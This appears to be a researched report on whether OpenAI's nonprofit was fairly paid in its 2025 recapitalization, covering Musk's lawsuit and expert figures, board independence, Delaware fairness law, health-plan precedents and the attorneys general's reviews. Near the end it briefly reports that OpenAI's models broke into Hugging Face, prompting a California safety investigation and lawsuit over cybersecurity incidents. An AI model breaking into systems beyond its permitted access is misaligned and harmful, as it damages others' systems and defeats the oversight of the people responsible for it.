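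OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so the $30 billion stake was 3.5 percent of the company. The share price had risen about 46 percent since the recapitalization closed, so the same shares were worth about $20 billion in October 2025. That is more than three times the most the nonprofit could have received from its own capped stake under the 2023 agreement.

The testimony shows how much one founder had gained from OpenAI's growth, but not how much he gained from the end of the caps. That depends on the cap on his old interest. If it was above $30 billion, he could have received the full amount under the old rules, but if it was $5 billion, most of his stake depends on the recapitalization. His potential gains also matter because tax law restricts what insiders can take from a charity.

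### The sums sought in Musk's lawsuit

During the trial, Bloomberg reported that Musk was asking for up to $134 billion to go to the nonprofit, while Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* put the figure at up to $150 billion. C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist hired by Musk, had calculated the $134 billion to estimate how much of OpenAI's value Musk himself could claim in return for his donations, not how much the nonprofit was owed.

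Musk had given about $38 million, along with advice and contacts. His lawyers compared him to an early investor in a startup, who may earn many times what he put in. On that basis, Wazzan estimated Musk's share of the gains at $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, DW reported. The upper figures total about $134 billion.

Wazzan multiplied three numbers: the value of the for-profit company, the nonprofit's share of it, and the part of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. With a $500 billion company, a 26.2 percent share and 50 percent credit for Musk, the result is exactly the lower OpenAI figure:

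$500 billion × 26.2% × 50% = $65.5 billion

The upper figure assumes a 75 percent share for Musk and implies that the nonprofit's holding was worth about $146 billion instead of $131 billion. Wazzan applied the same two percentages to Microsoft's stake.

Choosing the 50 to 75 percent range is the most subjective step. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the four factors behind it: Musk's share of the donations before he left in 2018, the stake proposed for him in a 2017 draft plan for a for-profit company, his stake in xAI, and his nonmonetary contributions.

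OpenAI's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), filed jointly with Microsoft, attacked nearly every part of the calculation:

- **Choice of factors:** Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI but ignored his smaller stakes in companies such as Tesla.
- **The 2017 draft:** It assumed that Musk would invest $100 million and become more involved, neither of which happened.
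- **Weights:** Wazzan never said how much each factor counted, so nobody could repeat his calculation.
- **Other contributors:** He did not estimate what Altman, Brockman, other donors or employees had contributed.
- **Microsoft:** The first part of the calculation already covered all the gains credited to Musk, so adding a share of Microsoft's stake counted them twice.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers also doubted the estimate. "Do I find it convincing? Not really," she said, according to PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. She still let Wazzan testify because she thought the jury should weigh the objections. She ruled that Musk could not recover the same money twice but postponed the question of double counting until after the trial. She never had to settle it because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle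 with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed who would receive the money. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he asked the court to return all wrongful gains to the charity, including Microsoft's gains and the equity of Altman and Brockman, with nothing going to him. The notice did not include a new total.

After this change, the nonprofit would have paid most of Wazzan's figure to itself. When OpenAI's lawyers had asked him how much of OpenAI's wrongful gain belonged to the nonprofit, he answered, "All of it," according to OpenAI. His original calculation would have moved up to $109 billion from the nonprofit to Musk. Under the new request, only the $13 billion to $25 billion from Microsoft would have been new money for the charity. Wazzan had also admitted that he had not calculated wrongful gains for Altman, Brockman or the company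 that held employees' units, so his estimate left out some of the people Musk was accusing.

Wazzan calculated the $134 billion without using the caps, and took the nonprofit's 26 percent as given without examining whether it should have been higher. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what the nonprofit lost when the caps were lifted.

### The defence from growth

OpenAI's defence is that every shareholder, including the nonprofit, now gains as the company grows. Taylor made this argument when the deal closed, Fortune reported. OpenAI's representatives later testified at trial that the nonprofit's stake was approaching $200 billion. Nadella argued similarly that the risks Microsoft took had produced a well-funded nonprofit, and suggested that Microsoft could have expected a larger share if OpenAI had become an ordinary company.

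By November 2026 the nonprofit's shares had roughly doubled in value, and the shares Microsoft held at closing were worth roughly $270 billion to $295 billion. No one who had kept their shares since October 2025 was worse off.

But the nonprofit would have gained from growth under the old terms too, and once the caps were met it would have received every additional dollar instead of 21 to 23 cents. The caps rose by only 20 percent a year, while OpenAI's valuation rose by 150 percent in the year after closing. After two annual increases, the 2023 caps would have reached about $396 billion. Adding caps of seven times the investment for later investors, with the same increases, would have brought the total to about $660 billion. With caps at that level, the old terms would have paid the nonprofit more than a 26 percent stake if OpenAI distributed more than about $900 billion, well below the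 $1.25 trillion at which investors valued it in November 2026. Growth is therefore a defence of the recapitalization only if much of it would not have happened otherwise.

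## Who negotiated for the nonprofit

The nonprofit's directors accepted the October 2025 terms on its behalf, and all but one of them also became directors of OpenAI Group. It is unclear whether anyone involved had the sole job of getting the best price for the nonprofit. The price is hard to check, since the option model's results range from a huge loss for the nonprofit to a sizeable gain. Hard bargaining by an independent seller would therefore be some of the best evidence that the price was fair.

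### Bargaining at arm's length

In an arm's-length bargain, the parties have no ties to each other, each wants the best terms for itself, and each can walk away. The seller may still misjudge the value of what it owns, but it has tested how much the buyer will pay. When the same people decide for both sides, no one tests this. Suppose the head of a charity sells its building for $2 million to a company she also runs. The price may be right, but she could have agreed to $1 million just as easily.

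Microsoft bargained for itself. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company's responsibility was to its shareholders and that it negotiated the best deal it could get, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). Microsoft was also well informed, because over its three investments it had won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in major decisions that affected Microsoft's use of the technology.

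The nonprofit had few people in a similar position. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui pointed out that the charity's original employees had moved to the for-profit company and had an interest in its success. Even staff who worked on safety could own a lot of stock. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his equity had been worth more than $10 million, Local News Matters reported. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the deal closed.

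Boards that can't bargain at arm's length usually rely on substitutes. The table lists the main ones and what is known about the nonprofit's use of them.

| Substitute | Purpose | What is known about the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent committee | Directors without ties to the other side negotiate alone | Unclear whether it had one |
| Its own lawyers | They advise the charity and nobody else | It had separate lawyers in 2024 |
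| Its own financial advisers | They value what the charity gives up and receives | OpenAI says independent advisers assisted the board |
| Fairness opinion | A bank states in writing that the price is within a fair range | None was public at closing |
| Full disclosure | Everyone who must approve the deal sees the relevant figures | Unclear what the directors saw; the public did not see the caps or the warrant's terms |
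| Power to refuse | The charity can keep what it has | The board could refuse, but investors could then have reclaimed billions |

### The nine directors

At closing, the nonprofit's directors were Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman (chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Lawrence Summers. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI classified everyone but Altman as independent.

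The OpenAI Files, a website by the watchdog groups the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, disputes that classification for Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the website documents that each of them runs a business that buys from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose app Poe gives users access to AI models from several companies. Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that finances data centers and energy projects.

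These ties are more worrying for the decision to restructure than for the size of the nonprofit's stake. The head of a firm that finances data centers has a reason to want the restructuring, because his firm gains if OpenAI raises more money and spends it on computing. He gains nothing obvious if the nonprofit gets 26 percent instead of 35. But someone who badly wants a deal to close is less likely to hold out for a better price, and a director whose company depends on OpenAI's products may hesitate to confront OpenAI's management.

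Another director, Fidji Simo, moved from the nonprofit's board to the company's management during the restructuring, becoming OpenAI's chief executive of applications.

Altman had the clearest conflict of interest, because he ran the company that wanted the new structure and had an indirect financial interest through Y Combinator. An old rule barred directors with a financial stake from voting on payouts. It is unclear whether that rule covered an exchange of payout rights for shares, or whether an indirect interest like Altman's would have counted.

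#### The case for their independence

Under the agreements with the attorneys general, a director of OpenAI Group is independent if they are not an employee or manager and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's own board decides who meets the second condition. Not For Private Gain objects that this lets directors approve their own colleagues. If Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi don't qualify, only four of the eight directors at closing were independent, one short of the majority the agreements require.

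The agreements add some protection. OpenAI Group must have conflict-of-interest policies, directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, and Altman can't sit on the audit, pay or nominations committees. But these rules govern the company's conduct after the deal, so they couldn't have affected how the directors set the deal's terms.

A better argument for OpenAI is that fewer directors had large personal stakes in the outcome in 2025 than on earlier boards. Greg Brockman, whose stake was worth almost $30 billion by May 2026, left the board in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, left the board the same month. He put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The old caps would have limited what either could receive.

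Microsoft didn't choose the board either. It suggested 14 possible directors after Altman's dismissal in 2023, but only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

Altman had more influence over the board's membership. He testified that he agreed to return in 2023 only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a new one that was stable and "would work with me", Piedmont Exedra reported. Directors who joined on those terms might have found it hard to tell him that his restructuring offered the charity too little. But Delaware courts don't treat this as proof of a conflict, because a director can owe a seat to someone and still judge that person's proposals fairly. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat.

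### Advisers, recusals and the vote

Most public information about the nonprofit's advisers concerns the first plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control. In her 2024 interview, Chan Loui said the nonprofit had good lawyers of its own. She thought Goldman Sachs was advising OpenAI and Morgan Stanley was advising Microsoft, but she wasn't sure. As she understood it, Goldman represented OpenAI as a whole in its negotiations with Microsoft, so it was not necessarily looking after the nonprofit's interests.

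She also wanted the nonprofit to have its own valuation experts, though she acknowledged that it might already have had some without saying so. Press reports at the time discussed a payment of $37.5 billion, and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had heard that $80 billion might be fairer. The nonprofit had reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, so the company may have had to pay for any advisers. Being paid by the company would not have made the advisers biased if the nonprofit's directors without conflicts of interest had chosen them and told them what to value.

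OpenAI later said that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, but that leaves this open. Advisers can be independent of OpenAI and still answer a narrow question. For example, a board could ask them whether 26 percent is within a fair range, or what the highest percentage is that investors would accept. Only the second answer would help the board bargain.

The parts of the process that remain unclear are basic ones:

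- **Approval:** how each director voted, and whether the vote was unanimous.
- **Recusals:** whether Altman or any director with business ties to OpenAI left the discussions or abstained.
- **A committee:** whether a smaller group of directors negotiated for the nonprofit, and whether it could have rejected the deal.
- **The percentage:** who proposed 26 percent, and what the nonprofit had asked for.

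Anyone with the board minutes could answer all of these questions. The directors may have taken all of the usual steps, but without public details, outsiders can't treat the board's process as further evidence that the price was fair.

The nonprofit's expected stake rose from between 9 and 19 percent to 26 percent, so someone improved the offer. The attorneys general may have done so. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes "extensive negotiations with OpenAI" that won concessions, and Delaware had its own financial adviser. Not For Private Gain credits the two states with most of the improvements in governance but does not say that they obtained the larger percentage. Musk's bid could also have given the nonprofit's directors a reason to ask for more.

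The control rights the nonprofit kept are weaker evidence of hard bargaining than they seem, because they also protected the directors. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. OpenAI's management therefore had its own reason to want some of these rights three months before it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

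In spring 2025, OpenAI convened an outside commission that included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had helped lead the conversion that created the California Endowment, a health charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the commission held public forums and recommended a clearer separation between the charity's mission and the company's commercial interests. The commission's advice was not binding, and it had no role in approving the exchange.

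When California's nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards. A similar arrangement could have given OpenAI's nonprofit a more independent representative. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts those foundations with OpenAI's nonprofit, which she says is tied to the company "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Taylor argues in defence that the charity gains as the company grows, but this leaves open who made sure that it received enough shares.

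### What the trial revealed

Several of the main participants testified at the 2026 trial, but reports of their testimony contain little about how OpenAI settled on 26 percent. According to Lopatto, Taylor said that the recapitalization had let the nonprofit sell equity to pay for work such as research on Alzheimer's disease. He also said that the board had turned down Musk's bid because it did not think one person should control the mission. The refusal shows that the directors could reject a buyer, but Altman opposed that bid too, and they would have needed more independence to reject a plan that he supported.

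Altman testified that he had disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Lopatto and Field (2026) report that he was speaking about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had invested, and that he left those decisions to the boards involved. His testimony therefore doesn't show whether he took part in approving the recapitalization.

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, made the most direct criticism of the process. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both the 2023 agreement with Microsoft and the 2025 recapitalization without adequately evaluating what it received in return. If the board never made a proper valuation, it could not have known whether to accept the terms.

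Schizer's testimony has limits. He gave his opinion on what certain facts would mean if true, and Musk's lawyer told him which facts to assume. By the time he testified, Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000. His criticism of both deals is also hard to reconcile with his deposition statement that the 2025 transaction itself was not his concern.

Microsoft's lawyer asked Schizer whether OpenAI lacked money for any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that it could have had more. The question is a poor test of fairness, because a charity can have all the money it needs and still have been underpaid.

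OpenAI answered with John Coates, a Harvard law professor, who said that Schizer had reached some of his conclusions without any quantitative analysis. Coates also argued that the nonprofit owned a smaller share of a much larger company because it had accepted outside investment, according to *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026). He said he would rather have 30 percent of $200 billion, which is $60 billion, than a much larger share of something much smaller. He is right if the alternative was, for example, 80 percent of a company worth less than $75 billion. His argument supports taking the investment, but it doesn't show that 30 percent was the most the nonprofit could have obtained for agreeing to it.

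Another of OpenAI's experts, the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel, testified that 92 of the 100 largest American charities have for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the charities he examined had less control over them than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own. His example was the trust that owns the Hershey candy company and runs a school. His evidence makes the structure look less unusual, but it concerns charities that own businesses, and the question of who bargained for the charity arises only when it trades away rights in one.

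### Delaware's entire fairness test

Delaware judges normally leave directors' decisions alone, even bad ones, if the directors were informed and acted in good faith. This is called the business judgment rule. It no longer protects a deal if most of the directors who approved it had a conflict, or if someone who controls the corporation was on both sides. The defendants must then usually prove that the deal was entirely fair, which has two parts:

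- **Fair dealing** covers the process: who started the deal and chose its timing, how the parties negotiated, what the directors knew, and how they gave their approval.
- **Fair price** covers the economics: what the corporation gave up and received, including its future prospects.

The judge considers both together. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the leading case, a company called Signal owned 50.5 percent of UOP and bought the rest for $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to work out that Signal would do well even at $24, and they didn't tell UOP's other directors. The $3 difference was worth about $17 million to the minority shareholders. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that Signal had not proved the deal fair, and said the result might have been entirely different if independent UOP directors had negotiated with Signal.

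A fair price can sometimes make up for a poor process. When Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity in 2016, Musk was the largest shareholder of both, and Tesla did not set up an independent committee. Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for Musk in 2022, finding that he had been too involved in the deal but that Tesla had paid a fair price. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

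The test can also apply to the directors of a charity. Most of Delaware's corporation law covers corporations without shareholders. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family foundation's stock, the state's Supreme Court judged the foundation's directors by corporate law instead of the stricter law of trusts. Under trust law, a court can cancel a trustee's self-dealing even if the price was fair. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders with no conflict of interest can also vote on a deal in which others are conflicted. A charity like OpenAI's has no shareholders, so the directors with no conflict are its main internal safeguard.

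Delaware made conflicted deals easier to defend in March 2025, seven months before the recapitalization closed. Under the new law, informed approval by a majority of the unconflicted directors can protect a deal in which other directors have an interest. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of at least two unconflicted directors must approve or recommend it. (Federal tax law has separate rules on approval by unconflicted directors.)

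Whether the nonprofit could have met these conditions depends on what counts as a conflict:

| Who had a conflict | Unconflicted directors | Could they have protected the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman only | 8 of 9 | Yes, by majority vote |
| Altman and the three directors with business ties | 5 of 9 | Yes, by majority vote |
| Everyone who also joined OpenAI Group's board | 1 of 9 | No, because Kolter alone could not form a committee of two |

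OpenAI has a good answer to the last row. Until the deal closed, the company had no separate board, and the directors' only duty was to the charity and its mission. But they were deciding how much the charity would own of a company that nearly all of them were about to direct, and they also had to keep its investors willing to pay. A judge could reasonably see that as a conflict.

Who negotiated for the nonprofit could decide a case because the nonprofit's loss or gain is so uncertain. Under the business judgment rule, that uncertainty would help the directors, since a reasonable board could have believed that 26 percent was enough. If the directors instead had to prove that the price was fair, it would hurt them unless their advisers' valuations narrowed the range. Musk's lawsuit failed because he sued too late, so it didn't settle the matter.

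### The board since closing

Summers resigned in November 2025. If nobody replaced him and no other directors left, only three of the remaining seven on OpenAI Group's board had neither a job at OpenAI nor business ties that the OpenAI Files questions. By May 2026 Taylor was still chairing both boards, ABC7 News reported, and Altman was chief executive of both organizations, according to Piedmont Exedra. The campaigners had argued after the closing that the head of the company shouldn't also run the charity. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

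The attorneys general gave the nonprofit one year from the closing to have a second director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. That deadline fell in late October 2026, and it is unclear whether the nonprofit met it or who else had joined or left by then. The second seat matters beyond its one vote because two outside directors would let the nonprofit form a committee under Delaware's new law even if a court considered everyone else conflicted. That committee could negotiate for the nonprofit the next time its interests differ from the company's, for example over a sale of the nonprofit's shares or a change to the warrant.

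## What charity law required and what the attorneys general decided

Nearly all the directors who accepted the deal on the nonprofit's behalf were also about to become directors of OpenAI Group, so the nonprofit's main outside protection came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both studied OpenAI's plans for more than a year and decided not to oppose the final one. Their decision is evidence that the terms were defensible, but neither state published a valuation, and California relied on information from OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit went to trial but ended without a ruling on whether anyone had breached OpenAI's duties as a charity.

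### A fair price and a charitable purpose

A charity's directors manage its property but have no right to any of it. Nearly every state's law requires the property to stay in charitable use permanently, according to an article in The American Prospect from about 1996 by a director of the advocacy group Consumers Union. When a nonprofit becomes a business, state law typically requires its full value to go to another nonprofit with similar goals. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation likewise irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes.

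A charity can still sell assets under this rule. A food bank, for example, can sell a warehouse if it gets what the warehouse is worth and spends the money on feeding people. But a sale at a good price can still be unlawful if the charity stops pursuing its purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity leased out its Los Angeles hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The California Court of Appeal ruled that the charity could not give up running a hospital, the main purpose in its articles of incorporation, even though the clinics were also charitable.

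Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would similarly have given up control of an AGI developer to pay for other charitable work. The October 2025 deal is easier to defend because the nonprofit kept its mission, its safety powers and its right to choose directors. The nonprofit's purpose is also much broader than running one hospital, so its board has more freedom in how to pursue it.

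A judge reviewing the October deal would therefore have to ask both whether giving up the old rights served the mission and whether the nonprofit received enough for them. Not For Private Gain says the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the mission, while OpenAI argues that the mission depended on the capital the new structure would attract.

### Who can enforce the rule

Shareholders can sue directors who sell a company's property too cheaply. The nonprofit's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and courts do not let every member of the public sue a charity, so attorneys general sue on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general has this role because OpenAI incorporated there. California's has it under a state law that also covers charities formed elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California, as the California Attorney General's Office (2025) noted in its memorandum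 with OpenAI.

California also lets a charity's own directors and officers sue, but those who approved a deal are unlikely to challenge it. Everyone else can only ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

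The strength of this protection depends on the laws and the officials who enforce them. According to The American Prospect, a 1995 Georgia law helped the state's nonprofit Blue Cross health insurer argue successfully that it owed the public nothing when it became a for-profit business. California's experience in the same period shows that a determined official could make a large difference.

### What happened to California's health plans

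In the 1980s and 1990s, many of California's nonprofit health plans became for-profit companies. Regulators were often unwilling or unable to intervene in the early conversions, and much of the money that charities lost went to former executives, directors and private investors, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*.

| Health plan | First figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | Valued at $360,000 in 1984 | Market value of $45 million less than a year later |
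| FHP | Valued at $38.6 million in 1985 | Market value of $135 million two years after approval |
| Health Net | Valued at $108 million in 1991 | Charity received $300 million and 80 percent of the new company |
| Blue Cross of California | Promised donations of at least $5 million a year for 20 years | Two foundations received $3.3 billion |

California law required a nonprofit health plan that converted to a for-profit to give charity its fair market value. Health Net's managers proposed to buy the plan for $108 million. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had calculated that price under general guidelines from the state regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. The managers would have paid $1.5 million themselves, and Health Net would have paid the rest over 15 years.

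After the proposal became public, outsiders bid $135 million, $200 million and $225 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Health Net turned them all down, as OpenAI's board later turned down Musk. But the regulator had rejected the $108 million valuation, and Health Net had to offer much more.

The California Wellness Foundation, the charity that received the money, started with about $350 million in assets and had more than $1 billion after later mergers. Its leaders wrote in a 2000 essay for Grantmakers In Health that it had received three times the company's original figure, largely because of public scrutiny. The managers bought 20 percent of the new company for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million.

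The bids for Health Net arrived within weeks of the news about the managers' offer, and the highest was more than twice that offer. They are better evidence that the first valuation was too low than a high market price years later, which can reflect growth, mergers and new capital raised in the meantime.

Blue Cross of California used a structure more like OpenAI's. It moved about 90 percent of its assets into a new company, WellPoint, and kept 80 percent of the stock. It called this a restructuring and argued that it owed charity nothing because the nonprofit still existed. The state's Department of Corporations approved the plan in December 1992, and a legislator later negotiated a promise of $5 million a year.

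In August 1993 a new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the matter and asked Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable duties. He found its answers inadequate. The plan he eventually approved created the two foundations with $3.3 billion, 33 times the promised donations in total.

The Blue Cross nonprofit already owned most of WellPoint, so the increase did not come mainly from a higher price. Mendoza got that wealth committed to charitable work, most of it under a board with a majority of new, independent members. Blue Cross is therefore a better precedent for objecting to who controls the OpenAI nonprofit's wealth than for arguing that 26 percent was too little. Public Citizen raised the objection about control in September 2025, when it urged the attorneys general to have any payment go to new, independent charities.

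The Blue Cross case also shows that a state can approve a deal and reverse its position within a year. But Mendoza could rely on a conversion law for health plans, and California has no equivalent for AI companies.

### The two reviews

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plan. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the plan. When she announced the outcome, she listed three aims: putting the safety mission ahead of profit, keeping the nonprofit in control, and ensuring that the nonprofit was treated fairly, financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

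The same announcement lists eight commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice obtained before issuing its Statement of No Objection. They cover control, the mission, safety, board membership, access to technology and advance notice of changes, but not the size of the nonprofit's stake or the terms of the warrant. Jennings may still have pressed OpenAI on the price, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also described her investigation as focused on putting safety before financial interests.

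California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had investigated for a year and a half and obtained concessions that ensured the proper use of charitable assets. OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. The memorandum with California is dated 27 October, and the deal closed the next day. His office knew OpenAI's plans well by then, but it had at most 17 days between the formal notice and its agreement not to object.

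Only one of the memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs, paragraph 22, deals with whether the exchange was financially fair. In it, California agrees not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, one of which is that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Bonta's staff may well have reached the same conclusion themselves, but the paragraph does not record a separate finding.

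The wording also sets a fairly low standard. "Fair or reasonable" is easier to satisfy than "fair and reasonable", and the memorandum never mentions fair market value, the standard for health plans. Investment banks use the phrase "from a financial point of view" in fairness opinions, in which they confirm only that a price is within a fair range, not that it is the best available.

The range can be wide. If the caps start at $272 billion and rise for ten years, the nonprofit's residual claim is worth $70 billion in the earlier option model with low volatility and $255 billion with high volatility. A $130 billion stake is inside that range, so a bank could call it fair even though it is more than $30 billion below the midpoint.

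Public Citizen proposed a much stricter test, under which the nonprofit should receive at least the value that removing the profit caps added to OpenAI. If removing the caps raised OpenAI's value from $350 billion to $500 billion, the minimum payment would be $150 billion, more than the nonprofit's whole stake.

This test is flawed because it measures what the change added, not what the nonprofit gave up. If removing the caps had added nothing to OpenAI's value, the minimum payment would be zero, even though the nonprofit would still have given up its claim to everything above the caps. If the change added a great deal, the test would give the nonprofit the entire gain and leave investors little reason to agree.

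### What a decision not to object means

California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the recapitalization but did not approve it, which left responsibility for the terms with the nonprofit's board. No court approved the terms, and neither state published the figures it had used.

California's agreement also depends on three conditions: no material change in OpenAI's business that would require updated information, no omission of important facts, and approval by the nonprofit's board. In paragraph 28, California states that it is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI provided and that it reserves all its rights.

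If OpenAI left out something important about the caps or the warrant, California could argue that its promise not to object no longer applies. California would have a harder case if OpenAI disclosed everything and the price turned out to be low. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, so a challenge to the October 2025 exchange could come as late as 2035. A court would struggle to unwind the deal by then, because many of the shares would have new owners, but it could still order a payment to the nonprofit.

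The state can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review later changes that require 21 days' notice. Changing the warrant does not require this notice, and neither does selling the nonprofit's ordinary shares, unless the sale changes who controls the company. The nonprofit could therefore make another costly deal without triggering a review.

### How much weight the reviews deserve

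The best reason to trust the states is that they could demand information outsiders lacked. If they obtained the full schedule of caps and yearly increases, they knew in 2025 what the public learned only from the trial in 2026. They could also have seen the warrant and OpenAI's financial projections. Most of the disagreement about the nonprofit's gain or loss comes from uncertainty over the caps and OpenAI's prospects, and these documents would have reduced that uncertainty considerably. Moelis worked for Delaware and had no obvious reason to favor OpenAI.

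The states had also pushed back earlier, getting OpenAI to drop its first plan. The nonprofit's expected percentage stake rose during their reviews.

The attorneys general's decision counts most against the highest estimates of the nonprofit's loss. Zvi Mowshowitz's figure of more than $250 billion implies that the old rights were worth at least $380 billion. A competent adviser who had seen the caps and agreed with that estimate could hardly have called it fair to exchange those rights for a stake worth about a third as much. But the decision is little help in judging smaller amounts, because an adviser's range could easily include both a $40 billion loss and a $40 billion gain.

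There are also good reasons for doubt. Nobody outside the states knows what Moelis assessed. It could have valued the nonprofit's old rights, or only compared the 26 percent with what investors would accept. A well-known independent firm working under a regulator's guidelines also valued Health Net at $108 million, and a rival soon offered twice as much.

California's attorney general wanted more than a good price for the charity. The state's memorandum opens with several statements about jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. Both attorneys general also wanted strong safety terms. They may have accepted a lower price in return. That could have been a good trade for the mission, but it would make their decision weaker evidence that the price was fair.

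Objecting would have been risky too, because an attorney general who opposes a deal may have to persuade a judge. California challenged FHP's valuation in court in 1985, and the conversion went through anyway. In OpenAI's case, a long lawsuit could have led investors to reclaim billions of dollars, so the attorneys general may have preferred a settlement with good safety terms to suing over the size of the nonprofit's stake.

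Renny Hwang, who is listed as signing the memorandum for the nonprofit, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, one of the nonprofit's subsidiaries. The nonprofit had no full-time staff then, so this may have been a practical arrangement. Still, California relied on representations from an organization whose lawyers worked for the business.

Publishing the Moelis analysis would settle much of the fair-value question, because readers could see which profit caps it used, how it valued the warrant and control, and how close the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was to the bottom of its range.

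### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk argued that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use them for the purposes he intended. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts were not specific enough to create a trust. Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

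On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely", according to Fortune (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and did not rule on Musk's allegations, according to the verdict form cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

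OpenAI therefore won without a court deciding that it had treated the charity properly. The jury also did not assess the price in October 2025. Musk sued in 2024, so the jury was deciding whether he had known, or should have known, about OpenAI's alleged wrongs years before the recapitalization. Even if he had won, the court could have relied on promises attached to his gifts without ruling on whether 26 percent was enough.

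Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult to win. When Musk should have known about the alleged wrongs is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would almost certainly be limited to a narrow legal question. A win for Musk would therefore probably lead to further proceedings in the trial court rather than an immediate ruling on the charity's assets. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal, and there appears to have been no decision by early December 2026.

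### What the states have done since

Neither attorney general is known to have challenged the financial terms since the deal closed. California opened a formal safety investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

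In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes a case about cybersecurity incidents, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports claims about deceptive safety statements and public nuisance. Neither describes a dispute over the nonprofit's assets.

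California agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had given it accurate and complete information, including about safety oversight. If the lawsuit reveals that OpenAI withheld important facts in 2025, Bonta would have grounds to reconsider that agreement.

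## Private benefit under federal tax law

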